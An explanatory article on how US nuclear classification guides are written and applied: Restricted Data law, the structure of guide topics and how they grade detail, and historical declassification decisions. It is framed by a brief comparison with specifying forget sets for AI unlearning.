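# Classification guides for nuclear weapons information, and how they compare with forget sets in AI unlearning

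## Nuclear secrecy law and the need for written guides

A classification guide is an approved written record that identifies specific information and states whether it is classified. In the United States, the Department of Energy (DOE) writes the guides for nuclear weapons information, alone or with other agencies such as the Department of Defense (DoD). Each guide consists of short numbered statements called topics. Trained reviewers compare a document with the topics to find which parts are classified.

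The Atomic Energy Act restricts "all data" about nuclear weapons and two related subjects unless officials have released it. With only this wording to go on, a reviewer could tell that a forty-page report deals with a restricted subject, but not which sentences to remove.

Research on controlled fusion is an example. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), a compendium of past releases, records that only two facts about the fusion reactor program were open in 1955: that the government was interested in such a reactor, and where the work was under way. In 1959 the government declassified everything about the program. The same statutory definition applied in both years, so a reviewer with only the statute could not have known that the sites could be named in 1955, or that the machine could be described in 1959.

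AI developers now face a similar task. Before they can remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning, they have to specify what to remove and what to keep.

### Restricted Data

The first Atomic Energy Act, approved on August 1, 1946, created the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, and a new legal category of secret called Restricted Data (RD). Arvin Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reproduces the definition of RD, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with all data on producing fissionable material and on using it to produce power. An item could leave the category only if the Commission decided that it could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

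That test was hard to pass because almost any technical publication might help an adversary a little. According to Quist, the Commission's second Director of Classification found it difficult to conclude that a release would do no harm. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force with amendments, relaxed the test by letting officials declassify RD if they can publish it without "undue risk", which allows some risk. The 1954 Act also added the word "design" to the weapons clause and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium.

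RD therefore now means all data on three subjects, except for data that officials have declassified or moved to another category:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

Read literally, the energy clause covers information about every civilian nuclear power station. In practice, most information about civilian reactors is open, but nobody could tell that from the definition.

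DOE's regulation under the Act is 10 CFR Part 1045, and its current text is in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*. Under this rule, new information that fits the definition of RD is presumed classified until the Director of DOE's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination" about it. The office also sets nuclear classification policy for the whole government, reviews documents and trains classification officials, according to DOE's *Office of Classification* page.

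The presumption follows from Congress's definition, which covers all data on the three subjects except what officials have deliberately removed. When a laboratory measures something new about a weapon, the result is RD immediately, before any classification official has heard of it. People in the field call such information "born classified". Ordinary national security information becomes secret only when an official acts to classify it. There is also a practical case for the nuclear arrangement, because DOE can release a fact later but cannot make it secret again once it is out.

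The presumption of secrecy holds only until the Director decides whether to classify the information. To classify it, the Director must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, the Director must not do so.

Under Part 1045, DOE can classify information as RD even if a person or company in the United States generated it privately, without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may make this decision. They must make it in writing and may not delegate it. DOE must then announce in the Federal Register that it has made such a decision, but the notice need not reveal any details.

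### Four categories and three levels

RD is one of four categories of classified information that a reviewer of nuclear documents may encounter. Each category identifies the legal authority for the secrecy and has its own handling rules.

Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is still classified, despite its name. DOE and DoD move information from Restricted Data (RD) to FRD when they jointly determine that it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and that they can protect it adequately in the same way as ordinary defense secrets. In 1948, Quist writes, the Atomic Energy Commission created a similar category, "Type B" data, mostly about the military's use of atomic weapons, so that people with only a military clearance could receive it. The 1954 Act provided for moving such information out of RD. When the United States exchanges FRD with another country, the handling rules for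 RD apply again.

Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI) concerns the nuclear programs of other countries. DOE and the Director of National Intelligence remove it from the RD category so that intelligence agencies can work with it. National Security Information (NSI) is the general category, covering subjects such as military plans, diplomacy and intelligence. It is established by a presidential order rather than the Atomic Energy Act.

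| Category | Legal basis | Who declassifies the information | Automatic declassification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD | Atomic Energy Act | DOE | Never |
| FRD | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(d) | DOE and DoD jointly | Never |
| TFNI | Atomic Energy Act, section 142(e) | DOE | Never by date or event |
| NSI | Executive Order 13526 | Officials with authority under the order | Yes, on a set date, event or time limit |

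The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that TFNI, the last column, had no name or marking of its own until 2010. Agencies handled documents containing it much like NSI and did not mark them as exempt from automatic declassification. But a fact about a foreign weapons program may be identical to a fact about an American one, which is never declassified just because time has passed. An agency could therefore have released an American secret by allowing the automatic declassification of a foreign one. The new name and marking were meant to prevent this. When DOE declassifies a piece of American RD, comparable foreign information also stops being TFNI.

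Within each category, a level grades the harm that disclosure would do. Part 1045 sets out three levels for RD, FRD and TFNI:

- Top Secret is for information vital to national security whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage".
- Secret is for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage".
- Confidential is for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".

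For all three levels, the responsible official must be able to identify or describe the harm. The threshold for Confidential uses the same phrase as the 1954 Act's test for release, so DOE has no ground for keeping RD secret if it falls below that threshold.

Level and category are separate labels, and a reviewer needs both. "Secret" indicates a similar degree of harm on an RD page and an NSI page, but the NSI page may be declassified on a date its classifier set, while the RD page stays classified until an authorized person declassifies it.

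### Information and matter

Part 1045 distinguishes information, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from the matter that carries it, such as a report, a drawing, an email or a file on a drive.

Different people decide what information is classified and whether a document contains it. For Restricted Data, the Director of the Office of Classification decides whether new information is classified and at what level. The head of its parent office, the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, decides whether to declassify it later. The Department of Energy (DOE) records these decisions in guides. Derivative classifiers, who are trained and have expertise in the subject, then determine whether a document contains anything that a guide lists as classified. They may also work from an earlier document that has a classification marking on each portion. They have no authority to classify new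 information themselves. When DOE revised the rule in 2018, it changed their title from "Restricted Data Classifier" to "Restricted Data Derivative Classifier", explaining that all their decisions are derivative.

"Declassify" therefore has two meanings. The Department of Energy (DOE) declassifies information when it determines that a fact no longer needs protection. An authorized reviewer declassifies a document after finding that it no longer contains or reveals anything classified. One decision about information can allow the release of many documents or hardly any. In the fusion case, the location of a site was unclassified in 1955 wherever it appeared, but a progress report that gave the location and also described the experiments could be released only after someone deleted the description. DOE notes more generally in its 2001 compendium that a classified document normally contains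 some unclassified information.

Guides let a few officials settle a fact's classification once, in writing. Many reviewers can then apply that decision to documents the officials will never read.

### The Tolman Committee and the guide of 1946

The practice is slightly older than the law. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, treated all atomic energy information as secret from the moment it was created. Quist notes that the project's leaders gave little thought to principles of classification until they began to consider releasing some of this information. They drew up a short set of rules for the Smyth Report, the official public account of the project, released on August 11, 1945. After the war, scientists and companies pressed for the release of much more information.

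In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, asked Richard Tolman to draft a declassification policy. Tolman was dean of the graduate school at the California Institute of Technology and had advised Groves during the war. He formed a committee of seven scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. The committee first met in Pasadena on November 13 and 14 and sent Groves a report dated November 17.

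The committee listed topics covering the project's six major research and production activities and put each topic into one of three groups: declassify immediately, possibly declassify, or do not declassify. It proposed that reviewers use the list as a "Declassification Guide". President Truman approved the policy, and Groves had the guide drawn up, dated March 30, 1946. The government therefore had a written guide to nuclear secrets four months before Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act, which defined them by statute.

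A dispute over how to read the guide followed almost at once. The Army applied it rigidly and would not allow publication of anything the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Several of the project's scientists objected that the committee had meant to give broad guidance and leave the details to the reviewers, who were experts in their fields. The scientists largely won, and the reviewer's judgment became an essential part of the process. Their objection applies to any such list, since its authors cannot foresee every sentence that someone will want to publish. By the end of 1946 the project had declassified about 500 documents.

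The committee's arrangement of subjects lasted much longer than its individual decisions. When the Department of Energy compiled its declassification decisions from 1946 onward, it took the basic outline from the 1946 guidance and added categories for subjects that had opened up since. The compilation's seventh edition, dated January 2001, still used that outline.

### Part 1045 and the change that did not happen

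DOE first issued a government-wide rule on RD and FRD in 1997. The present version of Part 1045 dates from December 21, 2018, and took effect on January 22, 2019. It added TFNI, separated the requirements for information from those for matter, and explained how DOE and its partner agencies can return FRD or TFNI to the RD category, which Congress had allowed after the 1997 rule was issued. DOE amended the rule in June and November 2023. In at least one administrative change from the 2018 version, the Director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security now makes the final decisions that an Associate Under Secretary used to make.

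In early July 2026 the online text of Part 1045 carried a notice that it had changed within the previous two weeks, but the notice didn't describe the change. The dates suggest that it concerned an expiry clause that the Department of Energy (DOE) withdrew before it took effect. A presidential order of April 2025 had directed several agencies to attach expiry dates to their energy regulations. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published on May 29, would have added a new section, § 1045.226, on July 13, under which Part 1045 would have expired on July 13, 2031, unless DOE extended it. Many other DOE regulations were to get one year, but the Secretary of Energy allowed this one five because it belongs to a group that protects the department's people, facilities, materials and information.

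DOE had promised to withdraw the measure if it drew significant adverse comments. It withdrew the measure on July 9, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's note *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). On July 13 the eCFR still listed § 1045.225 as the last section, and on August 6 its text of the definitions showed no amendment later than 2023. The rule's wording is therefore unchanged.

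The clause may return, because DOE published a proposed rule with identical provisions on the same day in May, and Foley & Lardner described it in July as still pending. If the regulation expired, its procedures would end, including DOE's duty to review every guide with RD, FRD or TFNI topics at least once every five years. Expiry would not make any nuclear secret public, because RD comes from the Atomic Energy Act rather than the regulation.

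## What a guide contains and how a topic is written

The Department of Energy (DOE) spreads its decisions about nuclear secrecy over more than a hundred classification guides, some broad and some very narrow. The *Joint DOE/DoD Topical Classification Guide for Nuclear Assembly Systems* (1997), or TCG-NAS-2, is somewhere in the middle. DOE has released a copy without the rulings, most of which are still secret. The introduction is almost complete, and it explains well how the guides fit together and how to read an entry.

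### Three tiers of guidance

CG-W-5, a policy guide that DOE shares with the Department of Defense (DoD), is at the top of the hierarchy. It outlines broadly what is classified about nuclear weapons. TCG-NAS-2 and the other topical guides form the second tier, and each expands on one subject in that outline. Local guides sit below these and cover individual components or systems, or the work of one site or program, in much more detail.

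DOE tells users of TCG-NAS-2 to look for a local guide whenever the information concerns a particular site or program, so a reviewer may need more than one guide for the same report.

DOE does not merge all its guides because, as it explains in TCG-NAS-2, weapons work has produced too much information, of too many kinds, for one document to cover in detail. The Department of Energy (2022) gives another reason in a report on its guides: people with a clearance may still see only the classified information their work requires. A combined guide would show every reviewer the rulings on subjects they never handle, and those rulings can be sensitive. TCG-NAS-2 itself was a Secret document containing Restricted Data (RD).

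TCG-NAS-2 also applies outside DOE. If another organization pays for the work and has issued no guide of its own, its reviewers must use TCG-NAS-2 for RD and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD). For National Security Information (NSI), they may use it only if the subject is within its scope and the agency paying for the work agrees. The rules differ because the law gives DOE control over RD across the whole government, but not over other agencies' NSI.

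### The layout of TCG-NAS-2

TCG-NAS-2 replaced a guide from September 1985. DOE and DoD officials signed it in March 1997, and DOE has since amended it by replacing pages. DOE issued six sets of changes between 1999 and 2003, then none for twelve years. The eighth set is dated February 5, 2019. An old copy can look current because the cover still has the 1997 date, so DOE keeps a distribution list and sends changes to everyone on it.

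After the introduction come nine chapters, two appendices (definitions and abbreviations) and an index. Each chapter has the same four parts:

- a general discussion of the subject;
- the reasons for classification;
- broad guidance;
- the topics.

Only the topics are numbered rulings. The other parts matter because no list of topics can anticipate every sentence in a technical report. The Manhattan Project's scientists made this argument against the Army in 1946. A reviewer who knows why DOE protects something is more likely to read a loosely worded topic correctly.

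The appendix on abbreviations includes a rule that an abbreviation has the same classification as the term it stands for, even when it appears alone. An author therefore cannot make a classified term unclassified by reducing it to initials.

### One topic, piece by piece

A topic on RD or FRD is one line containing a number, a statement describing some information, a level and a category. In the blank example in TCG-NAS-2, numbered 102, the level and category are written together at the end of the line. "SRD" there would mean Secret Restricted Data.

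The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for people who review government records, shows current markings with a double slash between classification level and category, as in S//RD for Secret//Restricted Data. Older documents may have a single slash, a hyphen, a space or nothing between the parts. The booklet also lists many words that may signal nuclear secrets, but DOE states that the list will not help anyone determine what is classified. A reviewer who finds one of the words in context sends the document to DOE. Someone with a guide then has to compare what the document reveals about the subject with the guide's topics.

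The real topics in TCG-NAS-2 are missing, so an invented guide has to serve as the example. Suppose that a government has developed a heat sensor called Kestrel, which has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Its guide could look like this:

| Topic | Information | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Fact that Kestrel exists | U |
| 102 | General principle of operation | U |
| 103 | Detection range | U/S |
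| 103.1 | Stated as "more than 10 km" | U |
| 103.2 | Any narrower statement | S |
| 104 | Coolant | U/C |
| 104.1 | Fact that a coolant is used | U |
| 104.2 | Identity of the coolant | C |

U means unclassified, C Confidential and S Secret. The category would be NSI for every classified entry, so the table leaves it out.

The statements describe information rather than documents, and they don't have to include the information they protect. Topic 104.2, for example, classifies the identity of the sensor's coolant as Confidential without naming the coolant. A reviewer who finds a chemical name in a maintenance manual therefore has to know enough about the sensor to recognize the chemical as its coolant.

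Under topic 103, a brochure may give Kestrel's range as more than 10 km. A test report that gives it as 14 km is Secret, and so is one that gives it as between 10 and 20 km, because both are narrower than the open statement. Even a guide this small requires some judgment. A slide that gives the range as "more than 5 km" literally fits neither subtopic, but a sensible reviewer would treat it as unclassified because it follows from what is already open.

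Besides a level and a category, an NSI topic needs a brief reason for the classification and a date or event for declassification, which government-wide rules require guides for NSI to include. A finished Kestrel guide might keep the exact range Secret until the sensor goes out of service, but RD topics have no such date or event.

### Ranges, subtopics and notes

"U/S" beside topic 103 means that information about the range is either unclassified or Secret. In TCG-NAS-2, the Department of Energy uses a slash to mean one of the two levels shown and a hyphen to mean any level from one to the other. "U/TS" means unclassified or Top Secret, while "U-TS" also allows Confidential and Secret. Elsewhere, the same marks can separate a level from a category, as in S/RD or S-RD.

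A range means that different facts about a subject have different classifications, and the subtopics or notes beneath it specify which facts have which. The range alone does not determine the classification of any particular sentence. If the Kestrel guide stopped at "104 Coolant: U/C", one reviewer could release the coolant's name while another withheld even the fact that the sensor has a coolant, and both could cite the guide.

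Notes contain details that would make a topic too long. They can define a word, refer the reader to another topic or state the event that ends the secrecy. Some are just instructions to the reviewer to classify a statement at the same level as whatever it reveals. The redacted copy of TCG-NAS-2 still includes one such note, although the topic above it has been deleted.

### Specified and unspecified weapons

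The level can also depend on whether the text identifies a particular weapon. DOE calls a weapon "specified" if the text ties it to a delivery vehicle or a system, or gives it a unique designator such as a B, Mk or W number or a six-digit part number. It calls a weapon "unspecified" if the text is about weapons in general. The same information often has a different level in the two cases, presumably because a remark about weapons in general is much less useful to someone studying a particular one.

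Removing the name from a statement about one actual weapon does not always make the statement unspecified. Under the guide's definitions, it can count as unspecified only if nothing makes the weapon identifiable, and a unique capability or component can identify a weapon as well as a number can. The reviewer has to look for such clues elsewhere in the document before deciding about the statement.

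Kestrel would be a specified device in this sense. A textbook's list of coolants for heat sensors falls outside topic 104 unless something in it points to Kestrel.

### Unclassified does not mean public

In TCG-NAS-2, the letter U means that information is not classified. DOE adds that this does not automatically approve the information for release, because other controls may apply. In *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Sinkula (2018) likewise tells the laboratory's reviewers that "unclassified" does not necessarily mean uncontrolled.

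One of those controls is Official Use Only (OUO). DOE can apply it to unclassified information that could damage government, commercial or private interests if it reached people who do not need it for their work. The information must also be potentially exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request government records. Trade secrets and personnel files are typical examples. A guide can contain OUO topics in the usual format, with "OUO" in place of a classification level and a note naming the exemption.

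If someone requests a document marked OUO, an official has to analyze it again and decide whether the exemption applies. Export controls and the rules for Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information may require separate reviews. So topic 102 would let an engineer describe how Kestrel works in an unclassified report, but the engineer would still need permission to post the report online.

### Entries from a released guide

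Some real topics are public. The Department of Energy's *Historical Records Declassification Guide* (2005), or CG-HR-3, covers old records that contain NSI. The Department of Energy (2006) sent a redacted copy to Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists in response to his Freedom of Information Act request. The guide was marked OUO, and DOE released some of the OUO passages. More recent DOE reports cite a later edition, CG-HR-4.

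Reviewers use CG-HR-3 to decide whether information more than 25 years old is open or must stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Releases Historical Records Declassification Guide* reports that 15 categories are exempt from automatic declassification, including naval nuclear propulsion and space nuclear reactors. The guide does not cover RD or FRD. Its topics have no classification levels because the records already have them. Each ruling is either "Unclassified" or "Retain Classification".

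Chapter 4 is about compromises, meaning unauthorized disclosures of classified information. Two of its topics divide the subject:

- Topic 4.1 is the fact of a compromise "without sufficient information to materially assist an adversary" in finding what got out. This is unclassified.
- Topic 4.2 is information that would give such assistance. It stays classified until the compromised information is itself declassified.

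Two careful reviewers could easily interpret "materially assist" differently, so DOE explains it with an example in the chapter's broad guidance. A statement that the *New York Times* published classified information in 1965 is unclassified, because a year of newspapers is too much to search without more clues. Adding the month, subject, title or author can narrow the search enough to make the statement classified. DOE treats laboratory reports the same way: an old memo may mention that an unnamed Los Alamos document on some broad subject contained secrets, but it must not give the report number.

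The marking beside topic 4.2 is [25X2; EV]. "25X" means the information is exempt from automatic declassification at 25 years. The presidential order then in force had nine such exemptions, and the "2" refers to the second, which covers information that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction. "EV" means the information stays secret until an event described in the note under the topic. Other topics may have a date or a number of years instead. Information that identifies a confidential human source has neither, because it is never declassified automatically.

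Other entries split their subjects on different grounds. Topic 5.1 covers the location of an unrecovered nuclear weapon or classified component. Subtopic 5.1.1, "Officially released", is unclassified, and an appendix gives examples of what counts as an official release. Subtopic 5.1.2, "Otherwise", is classified. The classification depends on whether the government has already released the location, not on how precise the location is. "Otherwise" covers every statement about the location that 5.1.1 does not.

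Descriptions of the threat that a DOE site's defenses must meet are unclassified in documents from before 1980. In later documents, they stay classified until DOE has replaced the description and no vulnerability remains as a result. A cutoff date takes much less judgment to apply than "materially assist", but it is crude, since a sentence from December 1979 may reveal as much as one from January 1980.

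Topic 2.11.1 concerns messages that threaten nuclear violence. The fact that a facility received one is unclassified, and so is the message's text if it reveals no other secrets. General studies of such messages are also unclassified if they contain no exploitable details. Scenarios and analyses that would help someone write a credible threat are classified.

CG-HR-3 also covers cases where no topic fits. In several chapters DOE declares that old NSI on the subject is unclassified if the specific guidance does not cover it. In 1946 the Army took the opposite approach, and anything missing from the list stayed secret. As a safeguard, a reviewer who believes that uncovered information still qualifies for an exemption must notify DOE's classification office, and the information stays classified until the office replies. TCG-NAS-2 has no general rule in favor of release. A reviewer who cannot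 settle the classification from the guide has to ask the classification office, which makes sense for a guide that deals largely with RD, where new information is presumed secret.

When a reviewer keeps an old record classified, the front of the record must show the guide and the numbers of the topics that justified the decision. If DOE later declassifies one of those topics, another reviewer can see which records to look at again. DOE therefore tries to keep the same numbers from one edition to the next. CG-HR-3 has a topic 2.1A between 2.1 and 2.2, probably because numbering it 2.2 would have shifted all the later ones.

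### How DOE writes and maintains topics

A technical analyst at DOE's Office of Classification drafts each guide with a working group of subject experts and classification staff from the sites it affects. Every agency involved in a joint guide helps draft it and signs the final version. Before new analysts write guidance, they typically spend up to three months reviewing documents full time, so they have already struggled to apply topics that other people wrote. The office's director approves all DOE guidance.

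The writer has to decide how broad to make a topic, which is hard. Broad wording covers sentences that nobody foresaw, but, as Sinkula notes, reviewers can reach different conclusions about the level or category. At Los Alamos, the classification office interprets such topics and can overrule a reviewer, but it does not issue a security infraction to someone who followed the procedures and read the topic differently. Narrow wording avoids many of these disputes but leaves more gaps.

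Full guides take a long time to prepare, so when the Department of Energy (DOE) makes a new decision, it can issue a classification bulletin, a guide of limited scope, and add the contents to the main guide at the next revision. According to DOE's 2022 report, declassification often starts when someone who works with a guide challenges a ruling. If the office agrees that the information needs less protection, it announces the change by memo or bulletin.

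DOE keeps records for each topic in addition to its printed line, including the reasons for the ruling, the history of its wording and searchable keywords. A "basis link" leads to the topic that implements the original decision, and "related links" lead to topics on similar information. If a second guide covered an aircraft that carries Kestrel, its topic on coolant supplies would link back to 104.2. If the government then declassified the coolant, DOE's staff could follow the links and change both guides. Without the links, the coolant might remain classified in one guide after it had been declassified in the other.

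The records also include "keystones", which DOE defines as tenets of classification that identify the specific information being protected. Several topics in a guide may protect the same information. In a longer Kestrel guide, for example, separate topics might cover test results, calibration tables and software settings, all Secret because a reader could work out the exact detection range from them. The keystone would be that range, and a writer deciding about a new kind of test result would ask whether it reveals the range. The Los Alamos "Keystone Principle" is a different idea, a rule against dividing classified information into pieces that are all unclassified.

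The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the government's NSI system, periodically asks agencies to review their guides. In the 2022 review, the Department of Energy checked whether each NSI topic fit current operational and technical circumstances and met the standards of the presidential order on NSI.

By September 2022 DOE had 128 guides, 88 of which contained a total of 3,374 NSI topics. The review did not count topics on RD and FRD, so the total number of topics is larger. DOE confirmed that it had carried out every recommendation from the earlier reviews, reaffirmed its use of keystones and revised the list of them.

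The 2022 review changed very little else. DOE recommended canceling one guide, keeping the information in 12 topics secret for longer, adding exemptions from automatic declassification to six topics and removing them from two. It did not shorten the duration of any classification. DOE also revises its guides between reviews, so perhaps the topics were already in good order. Another possible reason is that each guide's primary author checked it first, with working groups to deal with any issues, and an author may not be the person most likely to notice that a topic is no longer needed.

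## Fact, general description and specific parameter

Many topics in classification guides divide a subject by how much detail a statement gives. Most of the public examples fit into three levels:

- A fact is a statement that something exists or happens, or that someone uses it or is interested in it. It answers a yes-or-no question.
- A general description explains what kind of thing something is, or how it works in principle, in words that would fit many designs.
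- A specific parameter is a value, material, dimension, sequence of steps or other feature of one actual design, precise enough for a drawing or a calculation.

For Kestrel, the invented heat sensor, one fact is that it uses a coolant. An explanation of why cold detectors pick up fainter sources is a general description, and the coolant's name is a specific parameter.

These levels are a way to interpret how officials word their topics. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor Part 1045 ranks information by detail, so a reviewer cannot justify a release just by calling a sentence "general". The legal levels, from Confidential to Top Secret, depend on how much harm disclosure would do, and disclosing a bare fact can do more harm than disclosing a number.

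Officials often write "fact that", "fact of use" or "mere fact that" when they mean a bare fact, so the wording of a topic helps to identify its level. But the wording can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions*, a list of memos up to 2020, includes a 2018 decision to release the "fact of" a transfer of plutonium, but the decision's title also gives the amount (one metric ton), the two sites and the purpose. A safer test is how many possibilities remain once the reader knows the statement. A bare fact leaves almost any design possible, while a parameter may leave only one.

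### The presumptions in Part 1045

Section 1045.80 of the regulation (eCFR text) lists six areas of information that officials presume to be Restricted Data (RD) and 14 that they presume to be unclassified. Several entries on one list roughly correspond to entries on the other.

| Subject | Presumed unclassified | Presumed RD |
|---|---|---|
| Production of nuclear materials | General descriptions of the processes and their theory of operation | Details of the critical steps or components |
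| Weapon design and safety | Fact of use of features that reduce the risk or consequences of accidents | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives |
| Explosive yield | Yield range of a US test, such as "less than 20 kilotons" | Operational performance information, such as the yields of specific weapons |
| Properties of materials | Most properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if mainly useful for weapon design |

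The first three rows follow the levels of detail fairly closely, but the fourth does not. A physicist could state a property to the same number of digits in either of its columns, which differ instead in how someone could use the number.

Other entries also show that classification depends on more than the level of detail. DOE presumes that a general description of a production process is unclassified, but that a functional description of a nuclear explosive is classified. It also presumes that information relating solely to public health, worker safety or the environment is unclassified, however precise it is.

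The word "critical" also matters, because a detail can be exact without being sensitive, as in a drawing of a plant's parking lot. According to the Department of Energy's 2001 compendium, the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953 released non-critical details of how to build production plants where the work resembled ordinary construction.

DOE qualifies both lists with the word "generally", which it defines as "as a rule, but not necessarily in every case", so its presumptions can have exceptions. Someone who proposes to classify the fact that weapons have a certain safety feature has to explain why that fact should be an exception. They might succeed if the fact exposed a way to disable the weapon, because DOE presumes that vulnerabilities are RD.

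New information can also be an exception to the presumption for its area. The Director of the Office of Classification may decide that a new finding in a previously declassified subject needs to be classified, unless it is already widely available in the open literature. A derivative classifier still needs a guide, even for a report that seems to fall clearly within one of the 14 open areas.

### Decisions since 1946

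The best public evidence of how officials use these levels is a series of compilations called *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions*, or RDD. DOE published the first in June 1994 after searching half a century of files. The seventh edition, RDD-7, dates from 2001. It follows the original wording of each decision as closely as possible and numbers the decisions by year, so 55-5 is the fifth decision of 1955. Italics mark anything that a decision left classified.

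The entries in *RDD-7* are often terse and lack the context that a guide would supply. The Department of Energy therefore lets its declassifiers rely on *RDD-7* only when no other guidance exists and an entry clearly covers the information. *RDD-8*, dated January 2002, likewise warns that its descriptions are not enough to decide whether other documents are classified.

Fusion research passed through all three levels in about four years. The 1955 decision released slightly more than RDD-7's foreword suggests. Besides the government's interest and the sites, the Commission disclosed that the work concerned reactions between hydrogen isotopes. It also released designs of some components, detectors and diagnostic equipment, provided nothing connected them with the program.

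In 1957 the Commission declassified much of the general science, including theories of how hot, electrically charged gas behaves in a magnetic field. It kept classified any method of reaching high temperatures that was a significant step toward a working reactor. A later decision that year covered the design and performance of certain devices. In 1958 the Commission declassified the project, except for any device with a weapons application, and the full release followed in 1959.

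Officials can also release more than one level at once. In 1974 the Commission declassified its interest in separating uranium isotopes with lasers, and general descriptions of one part of the process. The descriptions had to be based on scientific data published by July 1, 1973. That cutoff gave "general" a fairly definite meaning, because an author could explain what was already in the literature but could not add the Commission's own results. The same decision also declassified specific numbers, namely the total research budget and its breakdown by installation.

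In a simpler decision from 1992, DOE released the principle behind a seal used in its uranium enrichment plants but kept the detailed design classified. A reviewer relying on that decision could clear a sentence naming the principle and would have to withhold a dimensioned drawing, but would have little guidance on a rough sketch.

DOE left less room for interpretation in 1979, when it released one sentence about the general principle of thermonuclear weapons. The sentence begins with "The fact that", and a note beneath it makes any elaboration classified. An employee may therefore repeat the sentence, but cannot add a small detail and defend it as equally general. DOE attached "no elaboration" or similar words to several later releases, including a number in 1998.

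The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* reports that in 2001 DOE released another bare fact, the "fact that gas centrifuge rotors are fabricated on mandrels". Gas centrifuges are spinning machines that enrich uranium, and a mandrel is a spindle or shaft. The decision appears in RDD-8, the last of the annual series, which DOE had marked Official Use Only and the Federation obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request.

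Specific parameters can be unclassified too. In 1952 the Commission disclosed that the core of an experimental breeder reactor, a type designed to make more nuclear fuel than it consumes, was about the size of a football and had a power density of 250 kilowatts per liter. The Federation of American Scientists' list shows that DOE later declassified the size of the US nuclear stockpile as of September 30 in each year from 2013 to 2017. In 2015 DOE released the yields of the three Argus tests, going beyond the ranges covered by the presumption.

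### When one statement implies another

The usual order, with facts open and parameters secret, has a logical basis. Suppose that statement A entails statement B, meaning that B must be true whenever A is true. Anyone who learns A can then work out B. If B is secret, A must be secret as well, at the same level or a higher one:

If A entails B, then level(A) ≥ level(B), where unclassified < Confidential < Secret < Top Secret.

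So if A is open, B must be open too. But if B is open, A may be either open or classified. The government can admit that Kestrel uses a coolant without revealing which one. A guide would be inconsistent if it released the coolant's name but classified the fact that Kestrel uses a coolant.

Part 1045 does not contain this formula, but it defines classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information. A document reveals B by stating A, even if B appears nowhere in the text.

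The rule applies to two statements only when one entails the other. The 1955 fusion decision is consistent with it, even though the Commission released detailed designs of some equipment while keeping more general information about the program secret. The design of a detector does not entail that a fusion program uses it, so an engineer could publish the drawing as long as nothing else in the paper, including the title and acknowledgments, connected the detector to the program.

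Declassifying one fact also does not declassify others of the same kind. After the 1974 decision on lasers and uranium, the Commission's successor agency made a separate decision in 1975 to declassify the fact that it was interested in separating plutonium isotopes by laser. Both statements were bare facts, and a reader might well have guessed the second from the first, but the first did not entail the second.

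### Ranges

An exact value reveals every range that contains it. Anyone who knows that a test had a yield of, say, 15 kilotons also knows that the yield was less than 20 kilotons. DOE can therefore release the range and keep the exact yield secret, but it cannot consistently do the reverse. When it declassified the Argus yields in 2015, every range containing them had to be unclassified too.

The narrower a range is, the less it protects the exact value. A range of 20 to 150 kilotons leaves a great deal unknown, but a range of 14.9 to 15.1 kilotons would be an exact value for most purposes. A guide therefore has to specify which ranges are unclassified, rather than treat all ranges as safe to release.

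The same reasoning applies to graphs. In 1948 the Commission allowed authors to describe how neutrons were distributed in a group of research reactors, but only as smooth trends, because finer detail might have revealed the spacing inside the reactors. In 1950 it released the spacing for one of them, CP-3 at Argonne National Laboratory. A more detailed curve for CP-3 could then no longer reveal its spacing, although it might still have revealed something else.

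In 1968 the Commission wrote this kind of comparison into a decision. It released the reactors' nominal power levels, from which readers could estimate production rates. It also released the cost of making certain isotopes with peaceful uses, on condition that the costs did not reveal production rates more accurately than that estimate.

### Negative statements

Whether "X is not used" reveals less than "X is used" depends on the number of alternatives. If engineers know of fifty possible coolants, learning that Kestrel does not use one of them is little help. If only two would work, they can infer that Kestrel uses the other.

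A denial can also help reveal a secret that it doesn't itself imply. If officials truthfully denied every wrong guess about Kestrel's coolant but refused to comment on the right one, the refusal would identify the coolant, even though each denial might be harmless by itself. To protect the answer, a guide has to cover both confirming and denying that Kestrel uses a given coolant.

In 1950 the Commission released the qualitative principles of breeding nuclear fuel but kept numerical values for the likely gain in fuel classified. It also declared that information showing a particular system will *not* breed was "not declassifiable". RDD-7 gives no reason, but a list of failures would have saved another country from repeating them and narrowed its search for a system that worked.

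In 1971 the Commission released the fact that the United States did not have, and had never had, a gas centrifuge pilot plant. The following year it released the fact that a site called the Component Test Facility was such a plant. If the Commission had wanted to hide the new plant's purpose, it could no longer have honestly repeated the denial, and anyone following its statements might have noticed when it stopped.

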